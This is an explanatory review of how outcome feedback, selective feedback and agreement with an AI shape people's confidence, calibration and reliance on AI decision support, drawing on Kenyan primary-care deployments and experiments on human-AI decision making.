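# Feedback on decisions and how well people judge their own competence when working with AI

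## Confidence, feedback and reliance: the problem and its terms

AI decision support is software that recommends an answer to a person, who then makes the decision. Doctors use it for diagnoses, banks for loans, and analysts for spotting suspicious transactions. People who work this way have to judge in each case whether to follow the software or their own view, and that judgment depends on how good they think they are at the task. They can check this opinion only if they learn how their decisions turned out, which in much work happens late, for only a few cases, or never. The worry is that without such feedback, some people will gradually come to accept whatever the software recommends and others to ignore it, and that this will reduce the software's benefit. These are separate claims, because people's reliance might shift in these ways without much harm to results, and the benefit might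 fade for reasons unrelated to feedback.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, illustrates the problem well. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In early 2025 half of these officers began to work with AI Consult, a program that sends their notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as they type. The screen then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that she has to acknowledge before going on. She can then change her plan or leave it as it is. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) followed 39,849 visits over eleven weeks, around 400 for the typical clinician. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

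Penda learns little about how those patients fare. It telephones them after eight days, but about 61% of the patients in the study did not respond. Those who did respond said whether they felt better, which is a poor guide to whether the clinician had decided well, presumably because most people with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician prescribes. Only about 4% said they did not feel better, yet independent physicians who read the notes found a clinically meaningful treatment error in 34% of the visits where the final signal on treatment was green, and in 68% of those where it was red. These percentages are rough, because two physicians reading the same notes agreed only fairly well on what counted as an error.

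Penda did regularly tell each clinician how often she left a red alert unresolved and which tenth of her colleagues this put her in. Many were surprised. These figures, together with coaching, helped cut the share of visits that ended with a red alert from 35–40% to 20%. Among colleagues who worked without the alerts, the share stayed at 40%. But each clinician's score measured how often she went along with the software, so rightly overruling a mistaken alert would have made it worse.

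In a later randomized trial of the tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs behind red alerts and rated about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians had followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% in part and 23.2% not at all, and the panel thought the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians probably could not have learned this from their patients' later health. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and treatment had failed in 196 of 9,347, or about two failures per clinician.

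### Confidence and calibration

Self-assessment is a person's estimate of how good her own decisions are. An estimate about a single case ("I am 80% sure of this diagnosis") is usually called confidence or self-confidence. Self-assessment can also cover her work overall ("I get about four in five right"). Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on 70% of the answers she gives with 70% confidence.

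High confidence is different from good calibration, but the two are easily confused because "more confident" sounds like an improvement. A specialist who is 95% sure of every reading and right in 75% of them is highly confident but badly calibrated. A trainee who is 60% sure and right 60% of the time is well calibrated, although the specialist still reads the images better. Miscalibration in either direction causes problems. According to *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, an overconfident physician may stop considering alternative diagnoses too early and order fewer tests, while an underconfident one orders unnecessary tests.

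The common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, use it for people in the same form in which machine-learning researchers use it for models. One sorts a person's N answers into bins by the confidence she stated, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

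ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose someone gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group. The gap is 0.3 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one, so the ECE is (10/20) × 0.3 + (10/20) × 0 = 0.15.

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because the formula takes absolute values. A person with nine right in each bin would also score 0.15, but because she was too unsure of her 60% answers. Small samples also inflate ECE. With only ten answers in each of these bins, a perfectly calibrated person would still have an ECE of about 0.1 on average, just by chance.

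More important for work with an AI, a person with a perfect score may still be unable to tell her good answers from her bad ones. Someone who is right in 65 of 100 cases and says "65%" every time has an ECE of zero, but her confidence does not help her decide which cases to hand to the AI. Ma and colleagues therefore also look at single answers. They count a wrong answer given with high confidence as overconfident, a right answer given with low confidence as underconfident, and the other two combinations as matched.

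### Reliance and its failures

Reliance means following the AI's advice, and researchers measure it by behaviour, whereas trust is what people report when asked about the system. The two often do not rise and fall together. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review studies in which people reported high trust in a system and then switched to manual control, and others in which people under heavy workload relied on a poor system they said they did not trust.

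Older research on alarms distinguishes "reliance", which means taking silence as a sign that all is well, from "compliance", which means acting on an alarm. A Nairobi clinician who moves on after a green tick is relying on the system in this narrow sense, while one who changes a prescription after a red pop-up is complying. The distinction is useful because missed hazards make people rely less and false alarms make them comply less. Studies of AI advice, including the one by Ma and colleagues, mostly deal with explicit recommendations and use "reliance" to mean following them.

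Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Applying either term requires knowing the right answer, which experimenters do but clinicians often don't when they make a decision. Researchers also disagree somewhat about which cases to count. Some include only those where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, because if she had already settled on the same wrong answer, the AI did not cause her mistake.

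Complacency is checking a system less than its error rate warrants. Bias against automation, also called disuse or algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. Both are patterns over many cases, so a single mistake is not evidence of either. A person who always follows a system that is right 80% of the time will be wrong one time in five, and that may still be the best she can do. Someone can also be complacent without making a mistake, because an operator who has stopped checking may go months before the system makes an error.

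Confidence matters here because people weigh the advice against it. According to Ma and colleagues, overconfident people may dismiss correct recommendations, and underconfident people may accept wrong ones. Drnec and colleagues likewise list having more confidence in oneself than in the automation as a cause of disuse. Confidence can also affect whether people get any advice at all. In an earlier version of the Nairobi tool, clinicians had to press a button to get a comment. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits. Some skipped it when a case looked familiar, so the tool could not help them if they were wrong about that case.

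### A hundred decisions

To illustrate these terms with hypothetical numbers, suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 yes/no questions. The person alone gets 65 right and the AI gets 80. Their errors are independent, meaning the questions the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than the rest.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| Person wrong | 28 | 7 | 35 |
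| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Following the AI every time yields 80 correct decisions out of 100. Ignoring it every time yields 65, so a person who goes from always following it to always ignoring it makes 15 fewer correct decisions. Choosing perfectly between the person's answer and the AI's yields 93, because both are wrong in the other 7 cases.

The person can do better or worse than the AI only in the 41 cases where their answers differ. The AI is right in 28 of these and the person in 13. If she cannot tell which cases are which, she does best to follow the AI in all of them, which gives 80 correct decisions. Following it in a random half of the disagreements gives 72.5 on average. To get more than 80 right, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules the AI.

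Calibration matters here because, with independent errors, overruling the AI improves accuracy only when the person's own chance of being right is above 80%, the accuracy of the AI. The person in the calibration example says "90%" and is right 60% of the time. If her 90% were accurate, she would be right in 69% of the disagreements she entered with that much confidence, and she should keep her answer. At her real accuracy of 60%, she is right in 27% of them. The rule is sensible, but following it makes her less accurate because she overestimates her chance of being right.

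Assuming that the person's and the AI's errors are independent is optimistic, because some cases, such as a blurred X-ray, are probably hard for both. The more their errors fall on the same cases, the less there is to gain from choosing well between their answers. Suppose the person is again right in 65 of 100 cases and the AI in 80, but both are wrong in 15. The person is then right where the AI is wrong in only 5 cases, so even perfect choices would give no more than 85 correct answers.

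### Kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback tells a person, after a decision, whether it was correct. It can come with or without an explanation. In the experiment reported in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, some interns learned only whether they had diagnosed a chest X-ray correctly, while others also learned why the correct diagnosis was right.

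Summary feedback gives the share of correct decisions over a block of cases, for the person, the AI or both. "You were right in 65 of the last 100 and the AI in 80" is enough to show someone that she should not ignore the AI, and so to raise her score from 65 to 80. It doesn't identify the 13 cases she should have kept for herself. Calibration feedback compares a person's stated confidence with her actual share of correct answers, as in "when you said 90%, you were right 60% of the time". This is directly relevant to deciding when to overrule the AI, but here too she has to work out which of her 90% answers were wrong.

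It also matters whether the feedback is about the person's own first answer, the AI's answer, or the joint decision she makes after seeing the AI's advice. In a single yes/no case the distinction hardly matters, because the outcome shows whether each of the three was correct, provided she remembers her first answer. It matters much more when feedback summarizes many cases. If she follows the AI every time and hears that 80 of her last 100 decisions were correct, she has learned the AI's accuracy. If she would have got only 65 right alone but takes the 80 as a measure of her own ability, she overrates herself by 15 percentage points, and she may discover this only when the system is down.

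The last difference is availability. Most experiments supply feedback immediately. It may also be delayed, like Penda's calls on the eighth day, by which time a clinician has seen many other patients. Often a delayed outcome is known but nobody passes it on. *Exploring current physicians' failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians* (Bowen, Chiovaro and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 38 physicians at two American teaching hospitals about 618 patients whose care they had permanently taken over from a colleague. For 17% of these patients, the two physicians were in touch afterwards, and the colleague initiated more than half of those contacts. The new physician had changed the diagnosis or treatment plan in 169 cases, which is presumably when the colleague had most to learn, but told the colleague nothing in 119 of them.

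Feedback is selective when people receive it on only some of their decisions, usually those on which someone acted. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in Nairobi. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur-like whoosh and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri learned that the alert was right because she acted on it. If she had ignored it, the boy would have gone home, and she might never have learned about the defect.

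Feedback may also be absent altogether, and people still form a view of the AI. Users of the earlier Nairobi tool rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of these ratings were a thumbs-up. Obong'o and colleagues note that nobody measured patient outcomes in that study. A person who doesn't see outcomes can always see whether the AI's answer matches their own, and judging the AI by how often it does is called the agreement heuristic. In the hundred decisions, the two answers match 59 times. But agreement cannot replace outcomes, because a person using it counts the 7 errors that both made in the AI's favor and the 28 cases in which the AI alone was right against it.

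## Theory: what people can learn with and without outcomes

Long before anyone took advice from an AI, psychologists studied missing outcomes to understand why people stay confident in judgments that predict little or nothing. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarize an explanation they published in 1978 for tasks in which someone judges a case, acts on the judgment, and later uses the result to evaluate the judgment. In hiring, for example, an employer can see how the people she hired turn out but can't assess the applicants she rejected, so she never learns which of them she should have hired.

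### Selective feedback and lasting confidence

The results she does see can also make her seem more skilled than she is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 applicants would do well in a job and that a recruiter cannot tell which ones. She hires 20, and on average 14 of them do well because most applicants would have. If the training given to new staff helps half of the other six do well too, she sees 17 successes in 20 hires and has good reason to think she is a good judge of people. But without the training, 56 of the 80 people she turned away would also have done well, the same 70% as among those she hired. The clinicians in Nairobi were in a similar position, since most of their patients would probably have recovered anyway.

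Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model whose inputs include the share of cases that would turn out well anyway (the base rate), the share the person accepts (the selection ratio), how much acting changes the outcome, and how well the judgment predicts it. They found that across a wide range of conditions, a person can learn to be overconfident in poor judgment and stay that way. The selection ratio matters once the judgment has some predictive value. For example, a recruiter with few vacancies takes only the applicants she rates highest, so she has a better record than an equally skilled colleague who has many posts to fill.

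People's habits make this worse. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that people tend to remember how often something happened, but that working out a rate also requires attention to the times it didn't. People also seldom look for evidence against their own view. The model shows only that confidence can survive in this way, not how often it does at work.

Their other example is a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service and they do tip better, possibly because of the service. To find out whether he can predict tips, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, and he would lose money if his judgment was good. Einhorn and Hogarth think it unclear whether people would choose to run this test even if they understood the problem. A doctor who wonders whether she is right to overrule an AI is in a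 harder position, because she would sometimes have to follow the AI against her own judgment, and she can hardly do that with patients.

Selective feedback can hide both too much and too little reliance on AI. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to her, and courts and hospitals have similar problems. A loan officer who wrongly refuses applicants the AI recommended will never learn that they would have repaid, so her bias against automation can continue for years without producing a bad loan. An officer who wrongly follows the AI's advice to refuse will not learn of the mistake either. Both find out about their mistakes only when they lend. The theory therefore predicts that errors persist wherever they lead to inaction, but not that selective feedback pushes everyone toward too much reliance or toward too little.

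Hogarth later drew a more general distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. An environment is kind when what people see while learning closely matches what they face when they apply the lesson, and wicked when it doesn't. In practice, much of the difference is in the feedback. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), an education blog post, describes feedback as accurate and reliable in kind settings and absent or biased in wicked ones. According to the post, Hogarth's example of a kind setting is weather forecasting. A meteorologist finds out the next day whether it rained, whatever she predicted. The recruiter's setting is wicked because she learns from the people she hired but uses the lesson to judge all applicants.

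People in a wicked environment may overrate or underrate their own competence. The recruiter becomes overconfident because mostly good results reach her. A radiologist who hears about her old readings only when a patient complains would presumably underrate herself. Even seeing every outcome does not guarantee a kind environment, because a clinician may spend a year learning when to trust a tool before an update changes its weaknesses.

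### What agreement can and cannot show

A person who sees no outcomes can still see how often the AI agrees with her. The following calculation illustrates this with the hundred hypothetical decisions from the previous section, where the person is right 65% of the time and the AI 80%. It assumes that the questions are yes/no, that the person settles on her answer before she sees the AI's, and that their errors are independent.

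Call the person's accuracy h and the AI's accuracy a. On a yes/no question the two agree if both are right, which happens in a share h × a of cases, or if both are wrong, which happens in a share (1 − h) × (1 − a). So

agreement rate = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

Here that is 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.52 + 0.07, or 59%. The person observes the 59% and wants to know a. Rearranging gives

a = (agreement rate + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

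She needs a value for h to use this, and without outcomes the only one she has is her own opinion of herself. The middle column of the table shows what she would infer. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for when 15 of the errors are shared, which raises agreement to 75%.

| What she thinks her own accuracy is | AI accuracy she infers from 59% agreement | AI accuracy she infers from 75% agreement |
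|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | over 100% |
| 65% (correct) | 80% | over 100% |
| 71% | 71% | over 100% |
| 80% | 65% | 92% |
| 90% | 61% | 81% |

If a user and the AI agree 59% of the time, a user who thinks she is right 80% of the time concludes that the AI is right only 65% of the time and ignores it. A user who thinks she is right 60% of the time concludes that the AI is almost never wrong. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but because they rate themselves differently, the first becomes biased against automation and the second is likely to become complacent. Anyone who rates herself above about 71% will think the AI is worse than she is, so overrating herself by about six or seven points is enough to lead her to that conclusion.

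The two mistakes do different amounts of harm. The user who ignores the AI makes 15 fewer correct decisions in a hundred. The user who believes the AI is right 95% of the time may lose nothing by always following it, but if she can check its answers, she will check too little, because she expects five errors in a hundred and there are twenty.

If somebody told her that her own accuracy was 65%, she could work out the AI's accuracy from how often they agree, without ever seeing whether the AI was right. Feedback on her own performance would then correct her view of the AI as well. But she would need a lot of cases. Over 100 decisions, the agreement rate typically differs from its true value by about 5 points by chance, and dividing by 2h − 1, which is 0.3 here, turns this into an error of about 16 points in the AI's accuracy. If she had seen whether the AI was right in those 100 cases, the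 typical error would be 4 points. To do as well from agreement alone, she would need around 17 times as many cases. Agreement is useless to someone whose own answers are no better than a coin toss, because she will agree with any AI half the time.

All this assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are independent. When both tend to fail on the same cases, they agree more often, and the person takes their shared mistakes as confirmation. With 15 shared errors, even the user who thinks she is right 80% of the time infers an AI accuracy of 92%. A user who knows that her own accuracy is 65% gets an impossible answer of 133%. She should conclude from this that the errors are not independent, because under independence she could never agree with any AI more than 65% of the time. But she still can't work out the AI's accuracy, because without independence, agreement of 75% is compatible with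 an AI that is right anywhere between 40% and 90% of the time.

### Weighting agreement by confidence

A person knows how sure she was of her answer, as well as whether the AI agreed with her. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people use their confidence in place of feedback. If someone is 95% sure of her answer and an advisor disagrees, the advisor is probably wrong, and she should trust him less next time. If she was only guessing, she learns very little from his disagreement. On their account, she credits the advisor with her own probability of being right when he agrees, and with one minus that probability when he disagrees. Her opinion of him builds up from these credits.

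They start from the agreement formula above and note that a person who takes the raw agreement rate as an advisor's accuracy will underrate the advisor unless she is always right. In the running example, she would estimate the AI's accuracy at 59%, below her own 65%. Her confidence helps her tell which agreements are informative. Suppose she is right in 80% of one half of her cases and guesses in the other half, which still gives 65% overall, and she can tell the halves apart. If she uses only the 50 cases she was sure of, the typical error in her estimate of the AI's accuracy falls from 16 points to 11, even though she discards half her data.

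To test the account, Pescetelli and Yeung asked 46 people to decide which of two boxes, flashed on a screen for 160 milliseconds, held more dots. They adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 71% right. After each answer, participants heard advice from one of four virtual advisors, each with a face and a voice, and could then change their answer. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others heard no tone.

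Since the errors were independent, a participant should have agreed with the better advisors in about 62% of cases and with the worse ones in about 54%. Participants overall noticed this small difference. They rated the accurate advisors as more competent and moved their answers further toward those advisors' advice, and neither effect depended reliably on whether they had heard the tones. The evidence is weaker for the 23 people who heard no tones. They were clearly more influenced by the accurate advisors, but the difference in their ratings fell just short of statistical significance. They also saw the percentage of correct final answers after every block of 50 trials, so they had summary feedback on their joint decisions, which many people at work do not get.

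A second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. Pescetelli and Yeung programmed one advisor to be right 80% of the time but to agree with the participant in only 60% of cases, like someone who knows different things and makes different mistakes. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed in 80% of cases because it repeated most of the participant's errors. The other two advisors agreed exactly as often as they were right. Without the tones, participants rated the advisors by agreement, and accuracy made no reliable difference to the ratings. Accuracy did slightly affect how far they followed the advice, which fits the idea that people use their confidence as well as counting agreements. With the tones, accuracy mattered most, but participants still gave somewhat higher ratings to advisors who agreed with them more, despite getting outcome feedback on every trial.

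In the third experiment, all advisors had the same accuracy and overall agreement rate, and differed only in when they agreed. One tended to agree when the participant was already sure, another when she was unsure. Participants who heard the tones gave the lowest ratings to the advisor who tended to agree when they were already sure. He is the least useful, because he mostly tells them what they already know. Participants who did not hear the tones rated him highest, although his lead over the advisor who tended to agree when they were unsure was not statistically reliable. Simply counting agreements cannot explain these differences, since all advisors agreed equally often.

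So people can use agreement weighted by confidence to judge an advisor without seeing outcomes, if the advisor's errors are independent of their own and their confidence is a fair guide to their accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung expect the first condition to fail often, because people share sources and ways of thinking with their advisors. It may well fail for AI too. The second condition fails for overconfident people, who lower their trust in the AI most when they are sure but wrong and the AI is right. In a computer simulation, Pescetelli and Yeung also found that agents who were poor at the task came to trust good and bad advisors about equally. If people are like these agents, those who are worst at a task, and so most need good advice, will be the least able to recognize it.

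A further difficulty in applying this to decision support is that a clinician usually has one AI and has to compare it with herself, so she needs to know its actual accuracy. The participants compared four advisors, so they only needed to rank them correctly. The credits are a poor estimate of accuracy. For the person who is 80% sure of half her answers and guesses the rest, the average credit for an AI that is right 80% of the time is 55%. If she took that figure at face value, she would overrule the AI far too often. The dots experiments could not reveal this problem, and other researchers have since looked for the agreement heuristic in people who take advice from AI.

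### How checking declines

So far the person has always formed her own answer, but in many jobs she can accept the system's output without forming one. She then can't even see whether she and the system agree. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), is the standard account of how people stop checking automated systems. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. On this view, complacency has more to do with how busy people divide their attention than with laziness.

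In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, a person starts with some tendency to monitor a system less closely, depending on her own attitudes and on how reliable the system seems. When she is busy, she turns her attention to other things and skips a check. Usually the system was right, so nothing bad happens and she has saved time. She takes this as a sign that the check was unnecessary, and she is more willing to skip it next time. They compare this to "learned carelessness", in which people become careless because their carelessness has done no visible harm. But if the system fails and she notices the consequences, her trust falls and she goes back to checking.

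How long the loop can run depends on the error rate. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of making an error on each use, and checking always reveals the error. The chance of 50 uses without an error is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so even someone who checked every answer would probably find nothing wrong. Fifty uses without an error are also poor evidence of how good the AI is, because an AI with a 0.1% error rate would produce the same result 95% of the time.

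Skipping checks then slows learning. A person who checks every answer finds her first error after 100 uses on average. If she checks one answer in five, it takes her 500, because she misses four out of five errors. Unless someone else tells her about those, the AI seems more accurate to her the less she checks. The loop should therefore be most dangerous with accurate systems. By contrast, the AI in the running example is wrong 20% of the time, so someone who checks only ten of its answers has an 89% chance of finding a mistake.

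But checking less over time can be reasonable rather than complacent. If a check takes five minutes and an undetected error wastes ten, checking a system that is right 99% of the time takes more time than it saves. Drnec and colleagues report that most users keep using and benefiting from a system that errs up to about 30% of the time, provided its errors are predictable. The loop explains how someone can end up checking less than she should without deciding to, because she sees the time she saves every day but mostly doesn't see the harm from errors she misses.

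People may also overcorrect. According to Drnec and colleagues, people tend to abandon a system if they expected a lot of it and then see errors they did not anticipate. Someone who has worked through several hundred unchecked cases with no visible failure is likely to expect a lot. After a single conspicuous error, she could go from being complacent to rejecting good advice, even though the AI's error rate has not changed. Regular information about outcomes should guard against both complacency and this overreaction, because she would know the error rate before an error surprised her.

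### Learning when to follow the AI

Even a person who sees full outcomes has to learn what to do for each combination of her own confidence and the AI's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that how fast anyone could learn this depends on how the two kinds of confidence are related.

In the model, a person faces a long series of yes/no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. Before each decision, she has some confidence that the answer is yes, and the AI displays its own confidence. She needs to learn the best policy, which is the rule that gives the best decision for every pair of confidence levels. Her regret is the total benefit she loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew this policy from the start.

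If the two kinds of confidence can relate to the truth in any way at all, she has to learn each pair separately. With four levels of her own confidence and 13 of the AI's, that makes 52 pairs, and experience with one pair tells her nothing about the next. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that for any method of learning there are situations in which regret grows at least in proportion to

√(|H| × |B| × T)

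where |H| is the number of levels of human confidence and |B| the number of levels of AI confidence.

Learning is easier under what they call perfect alignment. The word has a narrow meaning here. It requires that the true chance of a yes never falls when the person's confidence in a yes, the AI's, or both go up. The two need not show the same number or be sure about the same cases. Under this condition the best policy is a set of thresholds. When the person leans toward no, she should act only if the AI is very sure of a yes, and when she leans toward yes, a less confident AI is enough. She now has four thresholds to learn instead of 52 separate decisions, and every case at a given level of her own confidence helps her to place the threshold for that level. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a method whose regret grows no faster than in proportion to

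√(|H| × T × log T)

The number of AI confidence levels no longer appears, and neither does the number of human confidence levels if it is small compared with log T.

These formulas describe growth and leave out constant factors, so they don't give the number of cases a clinician would need. The gain from alignment also depends on how finely the AI reports its confidence. For a thousand decisions, log T is about 7, so alignment would help little if the AI only ever showed "low" or "high".

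The paper tested learning algorithms and did not observe whether people learn faster. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used records from two earlier experiments, one in which 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game and one in which 471 people judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and census records. They ran the algorithms on these cases in random order, 100 times. Alignment was imperfect in all the data, but the method that assumed it still had lower regret than one that learned each pair separately, except on the census task. In that task, the chance of a yes did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence, so a threshold rule did not fit. People may learn more slowly than either algorithm, or may not use thresholds at all.

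The proof assumes full feedback, meaning that after each decision the learner finds out the true answer whichever way she decided, and so can work out what the other choice would have brought. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of doctors who start an antibiotic before the laboratory culture is ready, since the result comes back whatever they prescribed. The assumption fails for a bank that sees repayment only on the loans it grants, and for a treatment whose benefit shows only in patients who receive it. Learning is at least as hard in these cases, because the lower limit on regret still applies. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open whether alignment still makes learning faster.

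## Experiments on self-confidence: what changes when people learn whether they were right

In the calculations above, two people saw an AI agree with them equally often but drew opposite conclusions about it because they rated their own competence differently. Feedback on outcomes could prevent this if it helped people judge their competence more accurately. But it might instead make them more confident, or make their confidence go up and down with their latest results.

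These effects can conflict. Suppose a clinician is right in 70% of her cases and estimates her accuracy correctly. At that rate, she will probably make three mistakes in a row at some point in a hundred cases. If this lowers her estimate to 50%, her confidence has responded to her results but become less accurate. If she was instead overconfident at the start, feedback can make her confidence accurate only by lowering it.

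Experimenters have to give feedback to some participants and withhold it from others to measure its effect. Several of the best-known experiments on confidence and AI gave feedback to everyone or to no one, so they support weaker conclusions about its effect.

### Feedback and confidence in joint decisions

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) varied feedback in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. In their experiment, 80 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors. Each picture showed vertical bars whose length indicated whether a product was faulty, but the lengths for good and faulty products overlapped, so nobody could get every case right. The students judged 60 pictures on their own, then 200 more with an alarm system that showed either a red bar reading "Sort out" or a green one reading "Pass".

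Half of the students had a strong system that was right 90% of the time, and half had a weak one that was right 70% of the time. Working alone, the students were right about 81% of the time. Someone who could not tell good cues from bad ones should therefore have always followed the strong system and never the weak one. After every decision, half of the students in each group learned whether they had been right.

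The table gives the results. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well someone tells faulty products from good ones, and is zero for someone who is only guessing. The percentages are a rough conversion that assumes people made both kinds of error equally often.

| | Confidence (1 to 5) | Sensitivity (d′) | Correct, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with feedback | 3.45 | 1.78 | 81% |
| Alone, no feedback | 3.40 | 1.79 | 81% |
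| Strong system, with feedback | 4.0 | 2.48 | 89% |
| Strong system, no feedback | 3.2 | 2.0 | 84% |
| Weak system, with feedback | 3.3 | 1.61 | 79% |
| Weak system, no feedback | 3.0 | 1.60 | 79% |

With the strong system, feedback made students more confident and more accurate. Students who got no feedback did not do reliably better than those working alone, although they could have reached 90% accuracy by always following the system's advice. Feedback closed most of the gap between their accuracy and that 90%.

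The students rated their confidence in the decisions they had made with the system's help in the last block, so the rise from 3.2 to 4.0 reflects confidence in the student and the system together, not necessarily in the student's own competence. When students worked alone, feedback made no difference to their confidence. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that practice may already have corrected any overconfidence, since everyone got feedback during 60 practice trials alone and another 80 with the system. This also means that the students "without feedback" had recently had plenty of it, like a trainee who practises on cases with known answers and then starts work on cases without them.

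Some of the extra confidence was probably deserved, because these students made better decisions. But with the weak system, students who got feedback were also slightly more confident without being more accurate, and the increase in confidence did not differ reliably between the two systems. The ratings also can't show whether 4.0 was too high for people who were right 89% of the time, because a scale from "not confident at all" to "very confident" can't be compared with a percentage. The experiment shows that feedback can raise confidence in joint decisions, but not whether it improves calibration.

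Feedback also did not stop students from using the weak system. With or without feedback, students using this system did slightly worse than they had alone, because they sometimes followed a cue when their own judgment was better. Overall, students who got feedback followed the cues more, and the increase did not differ reliably between the two systems. Students' trust in the weak system fell over the 200 pictures, but they kept using it.

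Feedback did not lower students' confidence in themselves or raise their trust in the system. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected it to do one or the other, because they thought that people follow a system when they trust it more than themselves, and that students underused the strong system because they were overconfident. The paper's abstract reports that feedback increased trust, but the ratings in its results show no effect (3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without for the strong system). Students' confidence when working alone did not predict how much they later followed the system or how well they did with it. After practice with the weak system, students trusted it less (2.5) than themselves (3.5), but still used it.

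The researchers therefore reject overconfidence as the main reason for underuse. They suspect that people treat the work as teamwork, feeling that they should make some use of a system they were given as an aid but also contribute something themselves. People would then follow a good system too little and a bad one too much, which is what happened.

This explanation fits the results, but the evidence against overconfidence is fairly weak. A trust rating of 3 and a confidence rating of 3 need not mean the same thing, so we may learn little from comparing them. Trust after practice predicted how much students relied on the green cues, with a correlation of 0.31. But that figure covers all 80 students, and those with the strong system both trusted it more and followed it more, so the correlation may only reflect the difference between the two systems.

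### Confidence that people take over from the AI

Many AI systems show a confidence level with each answer, and this can affect how confident people are in their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 Americans predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and each time gave their confidence as a percentage. The AI was right in 32 of its 40 cases, and its average confidence of about 80% was close to its actual accuracy. Working alone, participants were right about 64% of the time. Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right and, in the middle stage, whether the AI had been right too.

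During the middle stage, people's confidence in their own first answers moved toward the AI's 80%, falling for some who had been above that level and rising for some who had been below it. Their accuracy did not change, so improvement does not explain the shift. The shift was similar whether the AI advised them, worked with them as an equal, or made all the decisions while they watched. Much of it remained in the last stage, when the AI was gone.

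Feedback reduced how far people's confidence moved toward the AI's. Without feedback, the gap between people's average confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.53 standard deviations when the AI was introduced, and was still 0.41 below its starting point after the AI was removed. With feedback, the corresponding figures were 0.32 and 0.18, and the 0.18 was not statistically significant. The effect of feedback was small, accounting for only about 1% of the variation.

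Li and colleagues think that feedback let people also use their own results to judge how confident they should be. If so, it made their confidence depend more on their own record and less on what the AI displayed. The measure used cannot confirm this because it compares people's confidence with the AI's 80%, not with their own accuracy of about 64%.

Moving their confidence closer to the AI's would have made most of these people less well calibrated. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI. Someone who is right 64% of the time and reports 72% confidence is overconfident by 8 points. If moving toward the AI's confidence raises hers to 78%, she is overconfident by 14. Among these 201 people, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had a larger expected calibration error, with a correlation of −0.80 between distance and error after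 adjusting for accuracy. Another 25 people were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and for them being closer to the AI's confidence was associated with a smaller error. The same was true, more weakly, of the 44 who were underconfident.

The correlations for overconfident people follow largely from arithmetic, because if two overconfident people are equally accurate, the more confident one almost has to have the larger calibration error. Li and colleagues also grouped people by their confidence while working with the AI, and again afterwards, but not by their confidence at the start, so their figures don't show how much calibration changed in people who began overconfident. Before people worked with the AI, the more confident ones were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but in the later stages there was no detectable relationship. That suggests some harm, although confidence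 was only a weak predictor of accuracy to begin with.

Among the 90 people whom the AI only advised, those with a larger calibration error more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, and their final decisions were less accurate. They also less often gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Both patterns make sense if most of these poorly calibrated people were overconfident. Wiczorek and Meyer found no such link between confidence and use of the system, but they asked for a single rating of a whole block, while Li and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy across 40 answers.

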